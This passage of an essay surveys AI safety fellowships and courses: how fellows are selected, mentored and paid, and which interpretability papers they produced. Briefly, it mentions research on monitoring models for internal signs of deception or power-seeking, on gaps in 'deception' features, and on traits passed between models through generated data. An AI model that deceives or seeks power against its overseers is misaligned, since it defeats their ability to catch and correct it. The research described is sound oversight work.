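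The judges don't deserve blame for this. If a team looks for a simple mechanism for two days and doesn't find one, a judge can't tell whether the mechanism doesn't exist or the team had a bug, so the failure deserves less credit than finding a neuron that anyone can check. Critical work does well when one good example proves the point, as in the winning project on ROME. Prizes for promising ideas, like the one for Connect Four, also help a little.

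Nanda's sprint has a similar problem with higher stakes, since 32 people are competing for about eight places. A pair with an exciting result after one week could spend the second week trying to disprove it, as Nanda advises, but if they succeed they may have little left to show. His criteria ought to reward them for disproving it. A list of the sprints that failed would make it easier to judge whether this happens in practice.

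Shlegeris and Greenblatt think they differ from Nanda in temperament. Shlegeris thinks Nanda wants to write papers "that show something good happening", whereas he and Greenblatt tend to notice when research hasn't done what they originally hoped. Shlegeris has no real objection to Nanda's attitude, which he calls constructive, and Greenblatt considers it productive to find good projects and give them to MATS fellows. But it is difficult to maintain Shlegeris and Greenblatt's attitude in a two-week competition. They reached their conclusions about interpretability after more than a year of work, without having to submit results to a judge.

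Informative negative results usually need more preparation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether tools for reading activations help AI agents predict how a model will respond when someone edits its prompt. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that just read the transcript. That finding is useful because the researchers had built a system to discover unexpected behaviours and run the experiments whose results the agents had to predict. A pair might spend a whole two-week sprint building such a system and have no time left to use it.

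## How does a fellowship take a newcomer from a sprint to a paper?

The research phase of a fellowship gives people more time than a sprint does. At MATS, fellows work full-time with a mentor in Berkeley or London for 10 to 12 weeks, usually on one project. Those who came through Nanda's exploration phase work alongside fellows whom other mentors chose through the general application.

### From a pitch to a poster

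Fellows and mentors settle on a problem in the first weeks, and how much say the fellow has varies a lot. MATS's *Autumn 2026* describes a stream run by Anthropic researchers, who pitch their projects at an opening session. Fellows then have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences, and each project gets a team and a primary mentor in the second week. Fellows in a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks are assigned their topic. Lee Sharkey, who runs an interpretability stream, discusses ideas with fellows until they agree. According to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, he wants their projects to at least draw on his preferred ways of thinking about interpretability, which include parameter decomposition (breaking a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts).

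So even a fellow with a free choice usually chooses among questions a mentor already cares about. Garg read the project lists of four programmes and, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, calls fellowship projects "more like a bet than a menu".

About halfway through, fellows submit a research plan. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had former fellows grade these plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. At the end, fellows present their work at a symposium, which now includes a poster.

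In between, the main scheduled event is the weekly meeting with the mentor. MATS tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week. *What I like about MATS and research management* gives 30 minutes as the default, covering only what the fellow has done and what to do next. The figures probably differ because mentors vary so much.

Each fellow also has a research manager, who helps with almost everything else. MATS introduced the role in the cohort that *Winter 2024* describes, replacing a less active kind of support. In *About my Job*, a former manager in London describes meeting each fellow for about 30 minutes a week to review progress, plan experiments, set goals and work out what to ask the mentor. The manager also comments on drafts and sorts out expenses and access to computers.

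This manager had spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance, and found that they often didn't need to understand a fellow's research deeply. A manager who can't run an experiment can still ask why the fellow plans to do it before the others. Pushing back was harder, but a manager who is too supportive of a weak plan at the start may leave the fellow running experiments that can't give a conclusive answer.

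MATS fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18 per cent more done on average. For a manager with six fellows, that would be slightly more than one extra fellow's work (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). But people are poor judges of how much they would have done without help, so the estimate is at best a sign that fellows like the arrangement.

### Money, computing and extra time

The stipend lets people do this full-time, and the computing budget affects which questions they can ask. For the 12 weeks of summer 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $15,000 and $12,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel. That autumn MATS kept the stipend at $5,000 a month but doubled the computing budget to $8,000 a month. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS has promised $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. (Its home page gives a computing figure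 of $24,000 for the whole period, half that maximum.)

In the earlier MATS project on sparse autoencoders, properly testing one design change on real language models easily cost more than $1,000, so the summer 2026 budget would have covered about a dozen such tests at most. Someone studying GPT-2 Small would need far less money.

At the end of the fellowship, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS bases the decision on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and poster. About three-quarters of fellows stay on, which makes this step much less selective than Nanda's sprint. In the winter of 2023–24, mentors gave fellows an average score of 8.1 out of 10 on whether they should get support to continue.

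MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60 per cent of the total time its fellows spend in the programme. This is plausible, because if three-quarters of fellows stay for another six months, the extension adds an average of 19.5 weeks per fellow to the original 12. A paper credited to a 12-week fellowship may therefore have taken longer than 12 weeks.

### What a supervisor adds in 90 minutes a week

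Nanda's fellows work in pairs, and each pair tries to write one paper. Each pair meets him for an hour and a half a week and can ask him questions on Slack between meetings. Over 12 weeks, the meetings take 18 hours of his time, while the two fellows work about 960 hours in total.

Nanda thinks this can be enough because research taste is slow to acquire but quick to use. A fellow might need two months to discover that a project is a dead end, while someone who has watched three similar projects fail could recognize it in five minutes. He therefore sees his main job as supplying research taste while fellows develop their own.

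He helps fellows choose a problem and decide when to drop it. He suggests other explanations for their results, proposes experiments to distinguish between these explanations, and points out papers they have missed so that they don't repeat existing work. He also thinks some people benefit from having someone to report to, whoever it is. Former fellows have told him that he is good at finding flaws in their work and coming up with ideas, but that he can be blunt and expects them to work independently.

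The arrangement has changed little since 2023, when Nanda had nine fellows at once and mentored them in the evenings. In The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he said that "great research happens with two hours a week from me per project". He was surprised by how many capable people wanted to do this work and could mostly run a project by themselves. The arrangement also depends on that independence, since 90 minutes a week would not help someone who couldn't get the code to run, and his sprint screens out most such people.

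In August 2025 Nanda said that over the previous three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers, supervised more than 30 MATS papers and had 15 papers at top conferences. He also said that all his recent fellows had published their project as a co-first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference. By 2026 MATS said he had worked with about 60 fellows, but it gave no new count of papers.

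MATS as a whole reports more than 215 publications from 631 alumni, or roughly one for every three people. Nanda's figure is well over one for every two, even though his fellows usually share a paper. The gap is weak evidence about his supervision, because the MATS total includes people who worked on policy or have only just finished, and Nanda chooses his fellows partly by whether they can produce a result in two weeks.

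### A puzzle from a party

The histories of individual papers show more clearly who contributed what. The four papers below are all fairly well known, so they are examples of fellowships going well.

Nanda had explained how a small network does modular addition, but he couldn't explain how one combines permutations of five objects, another task from the paper that first described such networks. He told The Inside View that he raised this as a puzzle at a party. Two guests suspected that it involved representation theory, a branch of mathematics that describes symmetries with matrices, and one of them later sent him a first draft of an algorithm.

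Bilal Chughtai, a MATS fellow who had no institutional affiliation at the time, took up the problem and worked on it with Nanda and Lawrence Chan, a former Berkeley doctoral student who had also worked at Redwood Research. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), they asked whether different networks trained on the same task learn the same solution.

A permutation is a reordering, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out permutation $b$ and then permutation $a$ gives a third permutation, $ab$, which the network has to name. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that it does so in three steps:

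1. It looks up a matrix for each input, $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$. These matrices have the property that multiplying them has the same effect as combining the permutations.
2. It multiplies them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. It scores every possible answer $c$ by

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(\rho(ab)\,\rho(c^{-1})\right)$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $c$, and tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If $c$ is the right answer, $c^{-1}$ cancels $ab$ and leaves the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

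Clock arithmetic is the simplest case, because its matrices are rotations. For 7 + 8 on a 12-hour clock, the score of hour $c$ is $2\cos(2\pi(15-c)/12)$. The score is 2 for 3 o'clock, about 1.73 for 4 o'clock, and −2 for 9 o'clock, which is opposite 3 on the clock face. Nanda's explanation of modular addition turned out to be a special case of the new one.

In the main network, two families of matrices accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, even though there are 120 possible outputs. When the researchers kept only that part of the logits, the network's error on unseen examples fell by 70 per cent, so the part they discarded was mostly noise. Networks trained from other random starting points used the same general method but different families of matrices, and learned them in a different order. Someone who studied only one network would therefore understand the general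 method but could easily be wrong about the details of another network.

The first version of the paper appeared in February 2023, and the paper was presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. Nanda first mentored for MATS in the winter 2022 cohort, so the work done during the fellowship took a few months at most. Chughtai started with a question, a draft of the answer and a set of tests, most of them copied from Nanda's tests for modular addition. The remaining work was to prove that the algorithm is correct, find it inside a trained network and repeat the analysis for other tasks and architectures. As first author, Chughtai presumably did most of that work.

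The answer may still be wrong. Later in 2023, Nanda mentioned a rebuttal that was apparently "fairly compelling". He had not yet read it and said he was leaving it to Chughtai to check whether it was right.

### Probing for "social security"

Wes Gurnee, another fellow from about the same time, was already working on *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* in December 2022, and the paper was out by the following summer. Nanda describes it in the same interview. It is about how many neurons a language model uses to represent something like the phrase "social security".

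An ordinary linear probe can't show whether a model treats "social security" as a unit. Models keep track of the current token and the one before it, so a probe that can read every neuron can detect the phrase by adding "this token is *security*" to "the last token was *social*", even if the model never treats the two words as a unit. The researchers therefore limited the probe to the single best neuron, then the best two, five or ten, and measured how its accuracy changed.

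They found single neurons that seemed to respond to French text or to the ends of sentences. For compound phrases they found signs of superposition, with groups of neurons representing the phrases jointly. A model can store features this way if they are rare. Suppose two unrelated features each appear in 1 per cent of cases. Exactly one is present in about 2 per cent of cases, but both are present in only one case in 10,000, so the model seldom confuses them.

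Nanda now thinks the paper lacked a control. The team could have tested the probe on meaningless pairs such as "social lap". If a few neurons had detected those equally well, the result for "social security" would have meant much less. Here too, the team had good supervision, but nobody thought of the obvious test in time.

### The word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used Gurnee's technique in *A is for Absorption*, a paper from LASR Labs, the London programme. They asked whether the features in a sparse autoencoder mean what they seem to mean, and chose a concept with a definite right answer, the first letter of a word.

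An autoencoder trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S. It activated on most of them, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell it.

A different feature, which responded to variants of the word "short", contained the missing information. Its direction had only about a fifth as much in common with "starts with S" as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active on the word "short", so it contributed about the same amount. To test this, the researchers deleted the "short" feature, and the model became much worse at naming the first letter. When they removed only the S component from the feature before deleting it, the deletion no longer had a significant effect.

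Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. It happens because training rewards an autoencoder for using as few features as possible. The word "short" always starts with S, so describing both facts separately takes two features, "short" and "starts with S". If the autoencoder stores the S information in the "short" feature, it needs only that one and still rebuilds the activation perfectly. The team produced the same effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only in the presence of another, the broader feature stopped responding whenever the narrower one was present.

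They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing an autoencoder's size or number of active features didn't solve the problem. A safety team that relied on a "deception" feature could likewise miss particular kinds of deception, and couldn't tell this from the examples the feature does catch.

The four joint first authors were all at LASR Labs, and David Chanin was also at University College London. Their mentor and senior author, Joseph Bloom, had been one of Nanda's fellows in the winter 2024 cohort, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Bloom had maintained TransformerLens and wrote SAELens, the library the team used for the artificial example. Google supplied most of the autoencoders, and an earlier Anthropic paper had described how broad features split into narrower ones. The team's new contribution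 was to notice that some splits leave the broad feature failing to activate where it should, explain why and find a way to measure it.

The paper first appeared in September 2024. Google had released the autoencoders at the end of July, so the experiments on them took less than two months, which fits a 13-week programme. The team probably added some of the evidence after that first version, since one of the other models, Llama 3.2, only came out in late September.

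### The sentence that decides an answer

Paul Bogdan, from Duke University, and Uzay Macar, from Aiphabet, studied models that write out long reasoning before they answer. Neither organisation is an interpretability group, but either researcher may have worked in the field before. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) examines which sentences in that reasoning determine the answer.

One of their examples is the question of how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's initial estimate is 20. The right answer is 19, because 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count.

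An older way to find the important sentences is to stop the model after each one and force it to answer. That method favours sentences containing calculations. But once a model has decided on a plan, the calculations may be a foregone conclusion, and the plan should get the credit. Bogdan and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite everything from a given point 100 times, with the sentence in place and without it. They ignored reruns in which the model replaced the sentence with one that meant much the same, and compared the final answers:

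$$\text{importance} = \sum_{A} p(A)\,\ln\frac{p(A)}{q(A)}$$

Here $p(A)$ is the share of reruns that end in answer $A$ when a different sentence replaces the original, and $q(A)$ is the share when the original stays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model reaches 19 in 30 per cent of reruns when the sentence is replaced and in 80 per cent when it stays, and reaches 20 in the rest. The sentence's importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If replacing the sentence did not change these shares, its importance would be 0.

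Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt ("Wait...") consistently mattered more than sentences that did the arithmetic.

The team then looked for supporting evidence inside the model. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly the planning, doubting and checking ones. Sentences that received more of this attention also tended to have more effect on later ones, with an average correlation of 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. The team also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from the rerun method at 0.20 on average, and the correlation was positive in 19 of 20 cases.

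Bogdan and colleagues regard this agreement as substantial, since the methods measure partly different things and the reruns are noisy. It is still weak, and someone who used only one of the methods would often pick out different sentences from someone who used another. The main evidence comes from ten maths problems, chosen because the model got them right between a quarter and three-quarters of the time.

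Bogdan and Macar share first authorship, and Nanda and Arthur Conmy share the senior role equally. The author list doesn't show who thought of the reruns. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025 and the paper appeared in June, so the main experiments took five months at most. The team also produced a public tool for exploring the results, which is more than most pairs could manage in a two-week sprint.

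*A Toy Model of Universality* best matches Nanda's account of what supervisors contribute, since the question came from him and the remaining work was to check whether a proposed answer was right. None of the four papers is clear evidence that a newcomer can find a good problem alone, but Nanda doesn't expect that of people on their first project.

### Other streams and programmes

According to MATS's page *Arthur Conmy*, Conmy has moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, and his stream tests how well interpretability techniques work on real safety problems. He meets fellows as a group for an hour a week, often arranges extra conversations, and likes to pair new fellows with those on extensions. He looks for people who can already run experiments quickly, because he finds steering a project easier than teaching speed from scratch.

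Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) have more contact with researchers and do more mathematics. They work in ARC's Berkeley offices on a theory of how to explain neural networks. MATS lists a minimum of one hour a week with the mentor but says that two or three hours is not unusual, and fellows typically spend a quarter of their time working with other researchers or learning about their work. Most take on several projects rather than a single paper.

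LASR Labs puts people in small teams that take a project from idea to publication. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a stipend of £15,000 for 13 weeks, with food, office space and help with travel. Larkin describes the program's focus as concrete threats and loss of control over AI, so a newcomer who wants to follow *A is for Absorption* may want to check what the next round offers.

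| Programme | Length | Pay | Mentor contact | Usual output | Interpretability in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, Nanda | 12 weeks, after 5 online | MATS stipend | 1.5 hours a week per pair | Co-first-author paper | Yes, with a practical aim |
| MATS, Conmy | 12 weeks | MATS stipend | 1 hour a week in a group, plus extra calls | New techniques, or tests of existing ones | Yes |
| MATS, ARC | 10 to 12 weeks | MATS stipend | At least 1 hour a week, often 2 or 3 | Several projects | Yes, mostly theory |
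| MATS, Anthropic | 10 to 12 weeks | MATS stipend | Weekly project meeting | First- or co-first-author paper, often after an extension | Yes, among many subjects |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 | Shared by a small team | Published paper | Not its stated focus |

(The MATS stipend was $5,000 a month in 2026 and rises to $6,400 in January 2027.)

Anthropic also runs a fellowship, which produced the study by Karvonen and colleagues on tools for reading activations. According to Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom*, the fellowship's subjects include mechanistic interpretability and its computing budget is $15,000 a month, close to the most that MATS now offers. The fellows' projects vary widely. In one that Anthropic describes, a model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference, but only if both had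 started from the same base model.

SPAR is part-time and remote, so it suits people who can't leave a job or a degree for three months. For spring 2026 it listed 137 projects, some of them in mechanistic interpretability. In one, two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, planned to have participants look for internal signs of deception or power-seeking in a model, so that a monitor could stop a harmful action before the model carried it out.

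## Which applicants did these programmes choose?

Most people who apply to the best-known courses and fellowships don't get in. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, up from about 370 for the previous one. Its report gives the number of offers as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The correct number is more likely to be 35, because ARENA also reports that eight of the people it chose couldn't come and that 27 started. Twenty-six people finished the course.

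Twelve of the 26 participants held a doctorate or were working towards one, which made this ARENA's most academic group so far. Earlier courses had attracted more mid-career software engineers. Only one participant was working as a software engineer when this one began, and only four had done so for more than a year. Eight already had some experience of AI safety, and others came from fields such as epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. So most participants had done research before but were near-beginners in interpretability. ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

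MATS had a less academic intake in winter 2023–24, when it accepted 63 of 429 applicants:

| Highest degree, held or in progress | ARENA, summer 2026 | MATS, winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 46% | 28% |
| Master's | 31% | 30% |
| Bachelor's | 23% | 38% |
| No college | 0% | 3% |

Nanda tells applicants that he wants the most promising people, not those who look best on paper. In August 2025 he listed the backgrounds of 33 fellows from his four most recent cohorts. They included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur. At least 12 (36 per cent) were doctoral students, recent doctoral graduates or postdoctoral researchers, a higher share than in MATS as a whole in winter 2023–24. People with research training have an advantage in his selection test, which consists of doing research. However, five of his eight fellows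 in MATS 8.0 had very little experience of interpretability.

### Records and work tests

A programme can judge applicants by their record (degrees, publications, jobs and references) or by a work test such as Nanda's. A record covers years of work and is quick to check, but someone who has never had the chance to publish will look weak by that measure. A work test gives that person a chance to show their ability, but it takes applicants and reviewers many hours.

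The most detailed evidence on how the two compare is *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of MATS application data dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and isn't on MATS's website. Its notes refer to a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI probably did part of the work. Some of the text also contradicts the tables. For example, the section *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* describes the share of applicants with doctorates as shrinking, but in its table the share rises from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts. The data look like internal MATS records, but the analysis isn't reliable enough to support a conclusion on its own.

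In summer 2026 MATS began screening applicants centrally before the streams saw them, although Nanda kept his own process. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the streams. Mentors ranked 189 of them, meaning that each was on at least one stream's list of people it wanted, and MATS offered places to 126.

The screen relied mostly on records. A language model graded each applicant's materials, and for people who wanted to do experimental work the score was

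$$0.50\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

where $R$ is research skill, $T$ technical skill and $S$ soft skills. Half of $T$ came from machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent from software engineering and 20 per cent from mathematics, so mathematics made up only 7 per cent of the total (0.35 × 0.20).

MATS also reduced the research mark, $R$, for applicants whose research was in another area, multiplying it by 0.85 for a neighbouring field and 0.60 for a distant one. If the grader considered particle physics distant, a physicist's research mark of 4 would have fallen to 2.4, lowering their total by 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 4. That makes sense for a mentor who needs results within 12 weeks, but it puts newcomers from other sciences at a disadvantage.

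Some streams also used a short work test, in which applicants assessed an imaginary research project. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compared this test with the record-based score by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Among the 393 people who took the test, the AUC was 0.63 for the test and 0.62 for the record-based score.

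The two scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03), so a programme that used only one of them would have chosen a noticeably different group. Neither result shows which group would have done better research. Mentors also seem to have known the test results, and may have followed them. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI on the test. Their scores were as high as the top group's, but mentors ranked only three of them.

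### Mathematics mattered more than software engineering

The analyst also looked at what different kinds of mentor wanted. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of eight interpretability streams, not counting Nanda's, and the mentors ranked 41 of them. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* gives a regression on the 325 applicants with complete marks:

| Mark | Interpretability | AI control and oversight |
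|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1.16 | +0.15 |
| Research skill | +0.81 | +0.25 |
| Machine-learning engineering | +0.23 | +0.23 |
| Soft skills | +0.21 | +0.46 |
| Software engineering | +0.09 | +0.49 |

Each number is a measure of how much an applicant's chances rose with that mark if the other four stayed the same. The marks are standardised, so one step is one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average applicant and one better than five-sixths of the pool. The coefficient of 1.16 for mathematics means that one step up multiplied the odds of being on a mentor's list by about 3.2 ($e^{1.16}$). That step would raise a 7 per cent chance to about 19 per cent, while one step up in software engineering would raise it to less than 8 per cent.

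So the interpretability mentors apparently cared most about mathematics, the skill that counted least in the central score. This is plausible, since much of the field's work is linear algebra, but the estimate is rough. It rests on at most 41 successes, and the analyst gives no margins of error. A high mark in mathematics may also partly reflect something else, such as a physics degree. The coefficients describe whom mentors chose, not necessarily who would have done well.

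### Nanda's trainees and the central screen

Nanda's stream allows a more direct comparison of the two methods. According to the timetable Ha circulated, Nanda planned to announce his decisions around mid-January 2026, shortly before MATS's general application closed. People he had accepted for the exploration phase could therefore also apply to other streams, in case they didn't reach his research phase.

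In *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, the analyst found 23 of his trainees in the general data. At least one stream later ranked eight of the 14 who had failed the central screen (57 per cent) and five of the nine who had passed it (56 per cent). Mentors ranked none of the 892 other experimental applicants whom the screen had rejected and MATS hadn't let through by a special route.

The eight successes are weak evidence that Nanda's work test finds talented people whom records miss. The stream that ranked these applicants may have been Nanda's own, and *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, a summary of this part of the analysis, says that it mostly was. If so, the successes show only that Nanda wanted people he had already picked. The sample is also so small that the true success rate for people like the 14 could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths.

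Even if Nanda did all the ranking, his choices often differed from the central screen's results, since 14 of his 23 trainees would have failed the screen. Finding out which method chose better would require comparing the research of trainees who passed the screen with that of trainees who failed it.

### Coding tests and later performance

MATS has data on later performance for another kind of test. Three earlier cohorts took the same timed coding assessment from a company called CodeSignal, and their mentors later rated them. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* gives the results:

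| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Coding scores predicted admission fairly well, partly because reviewers could see them. But fellows with higher scores didn't get higher ratings from their mentors. The analyst calls this a paradox and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

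The recommendation goes further than the evidence, because the ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted. In an invented example, applicants get marks from 1 to 5 for coding and for research, all 25 combinations are equally common, and a person's performance is the total. Among all applicants, coding and performance have a correlation of 0.71. If the programme admits only people with a total of at least 8, six combinations qualify, and the correlation among them falls to 0.50, although coding matters as much as before. Anyone with a 3 for coding needs a 5 for research to get in, and the higher research mark offsets the weaker coding.

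The effect can even create a negative correlation. If performance depended on research alone, its correlation with coding would be zero among all 25 combinations but −0.50 among the six.

The same thing happens in the MATS data. In *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, the central score has an AUC of 0.82 among all 1,683 experimental applicants, but only 0.68 among the 791 who reached the streams. The screen had already removed many of the weaker engineers, which may also help explain why software engineering seemed to matter so little to interpretability mentors.

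A coding test could therefore still help reject people who can't program well enough, even if it can't identify the best of those who can. With about 60 or 70 fellows per cohort, the correlations also have margins of error of about ±0.25, so a small benefit remains possible.

Mentors' ratings are a crude measure too. Mentors gave each fellow four marks, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in these marks to a single overall impression. Mentors who like a fellow's work apparently tend to give higher marks in all four categories.

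Other parts of the application did little better at predicting the ratings. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that coding scores, education and reviewers' marks together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in the three cohorts. These figures are probably too high, because the analyst fitted several predictors to fewer than 70 people and didn't test them on anyone else. Much of a fellow's performance may depend on the project and how well they get on with the mentor, which nobody can know from an application.

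Experienced researchers also misjudge newcomers. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) includes a report from an anonymous senior researcher who rated 60 junior people they had met before 2021. The researcher rated how promising each person had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, on a 10-point scale. The average rating rose by only 0.05, but the standard deviation of the changes was 1.37, which is large when most ratings were between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked most promising had originally seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher guessed the original ratings from memory, so hindsight may have made the first impressions look more accurate than they were.

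Beth Barnes, who contributed to the same article, thinks she probably fell short of the usual standard on MLAB's coding test. She got in anyway, and she learned from working in pairs that she wasn't much slower than people with strong reputations. By 2023 she was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center. Her case shows that a coding test can underrate an applicant, though not how often it does.

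### Who is left out

Nanda's 20-hour limit for the unpaid work test is fair to people who have the time, but a parent with a full-time job may not have that many free hours before the deadline. MATS's general application starts more gently, with a form that MATS expects to take one to two hours, but later stages add up. One applicant to the summer 2024 cohort recorded 31 hours, including nine interviews in a single week. (This person had an unusually large number of interviews and turned down MATS in the end.)

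Applicants with jobs face a harder choice if they are accepted. In Nanda's 2026 round, they had about three weeks between his decision and the start of the exploration phase, which didn't guarantee a research place afterwards. ARENA gave about six weeks' notice, and eight of the 35 people it chose still couldn't attend.

Stipends help, but it is hard to know how large they need to be. MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 after surveying former fellows, 35 per cent of whom said they would have taken part unpaid. MATS acknowledged that the survey couldn't include anyone who had stayed away because the pay was too low. The cut paid for about 18 more places. MATS has since raised the stipend again.

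Time zones make the online exploration phase harder for some participants. In February, Nanda's early-evening events run from 10.30 pm to 1.30 am in India and from 2 to 5 am in Japan. He says people can benefit without attending, but those who miss the events probably have fewer chances to get to know a partner for the sprint.

Applicants who already know people in the field do better. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of the rest. Some of that advantage must reflect real experience. In the one cohort with the necessary data, fellows with such a referee later got slightly better ratings from their mentors, 7.65 against 7.31, according to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. But once the analyst accounted for the marks from MATS's central reviewers, knowing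 whether a fellow had such a referee did not improve the prediction of those ratings. Newcomers without contacts may therefore be at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with ability.

Women made up 31 per cent of the summer 2026 MATS applicants who gave their gender. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that 7.0 per cent of these women were successful, compared with 8.3 per cent of the men. Women had done slightly better than men in two of the three previous cohorts, so the imbalance comes mainly from who applies. ARENA's summer 2026 course had a similar imbalance, as seven of the 26 people who finished were women.

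LawrenceC knew a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or REMIX rejected them, which is a pity when the judgements are so unreliable. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 15.2 per cent of returning applicants and 6.2 per cent of first-time applicants, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. These figures suggest that one rejection isn't a good reason to stop, though they don't prove that persistence helps, because those who reapply are probably stronger than those who give up.

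### Iterators, connectors and career-seekers

Critics of MATS think competition also changes what kind of researcher gets in. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* distinguishes iterators, who advance established lines of research, from connectors, who work on new approaches. Funders interviewed for it thought there were plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few promising existing topics and fewer speculative new ones.

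Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, doesn't think AI safety researchers need a doctorate and hopes the field can become less elite, but he defends selective admission. In an online discussion in late 2025, he said MATS had raised its standard with every programme for four years. The acceptance rate had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage. He also said coding scores, mentors' ratings and job placements had consistently improved.

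One critic, who hires for Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that the typical fellow had obviously become worse. The acceptance rate would also fall if MATS had become a good way into highly paid AI jobs and was attracting people who mainly wanted those. Such applicants learn what selectors look for, so their scores can rise even if their interest in safety doesn't. The critic claimed that by the end of a programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival, but Kidd said this was wrong.

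A person who attended both MATS 4.0 and MATS 8.0 thought quality had gone down slightly. In the later cohort, they met fewer people who were really impressive, but also fewer who were "very incompetent". Some fellows had apparently never thought much about existential risk, though most were very concerned. These are one person's impressions, but they fit with a stricter screen, which might remove the weakest applicants without finding more of the exceptional ones, especially if exceptional people are as hard to recognise as the senior researcher's ratings suggest.

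Mentors' ratings don't settle the argument. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives average ratings of 7.2, 7.3, 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for cohorts 6.0 to 9.0. These averages don't show the consistent rise Kidd described, but they don't show a decline either. The mentors also changed from one cohort to the next, and the critic suspected that any improvement came from adding mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill.

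Kidd accepts much of this description. He agrees that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out experiments and thinks the proportion of connectors has fallen, although their number has generally risen as MATS has grown. He sees the emphasis on experiments as a strength. So the disagreement is largely about which researchers the field needs, which can't be settled with admissions statistics. A commenter on MATS's winter 2023–24 retrospective had already argued that fellows' research interests partly result from how MATS chooses mentors and applicants.

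ARENA tries to screen out people who only want a job in AI. Its first criterion is how likely an applicant is to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general, and it advertises mainly where people already know about AI safety. This probably keeps out some job-seekers, but also some people who would care about safety if they had heard of it.

People suited to conceptual work can have trouble finding a mentor. One would-be applicant to MATS, with no doctorate or coding skills, struggled to find someone who would let a fellow think, write and take criticism until they had an idea worth pursuing. Most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis. In summer 2026, MATS made offers to 5.2 per cent of people who expressed an interest in theory and 6.4 per cent of those interested in experimental work, which doesn't suggest that it shuts theorists out. But applicants could choose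 both, and theory at MATS includes mathematical work like the Alignment Research Center's, which is not what this person had in mind.

A MATS mentor in the same discussion blamed career incentives, because fellows benefit most from projects that others can easily recognise as achievements. For the latest cohort, the mentor deliberately chose people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. Kidd thinks demand for connectors may recover as AI takes over more of the iterators' work. If it does, skill at running experiments will become a poorer guide to whom mentors should choose.

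## Which research projects did these routes favour?

Even a fellow who can run experiments quickly needs a project that one or two people can finish within weeks on a modest budget. These limits favour projects that use a small open model and an existing method to study a narrow behaviour, such as choosing between "a" and "an". If the limits shaped what newcomers studied, most of their projects should have all three features.

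### Sixteen projects

Sixteen of the better-documented projects give a rough test. These seven are from 2022–23:

| Project | Route | What they studied | Method | Aim |
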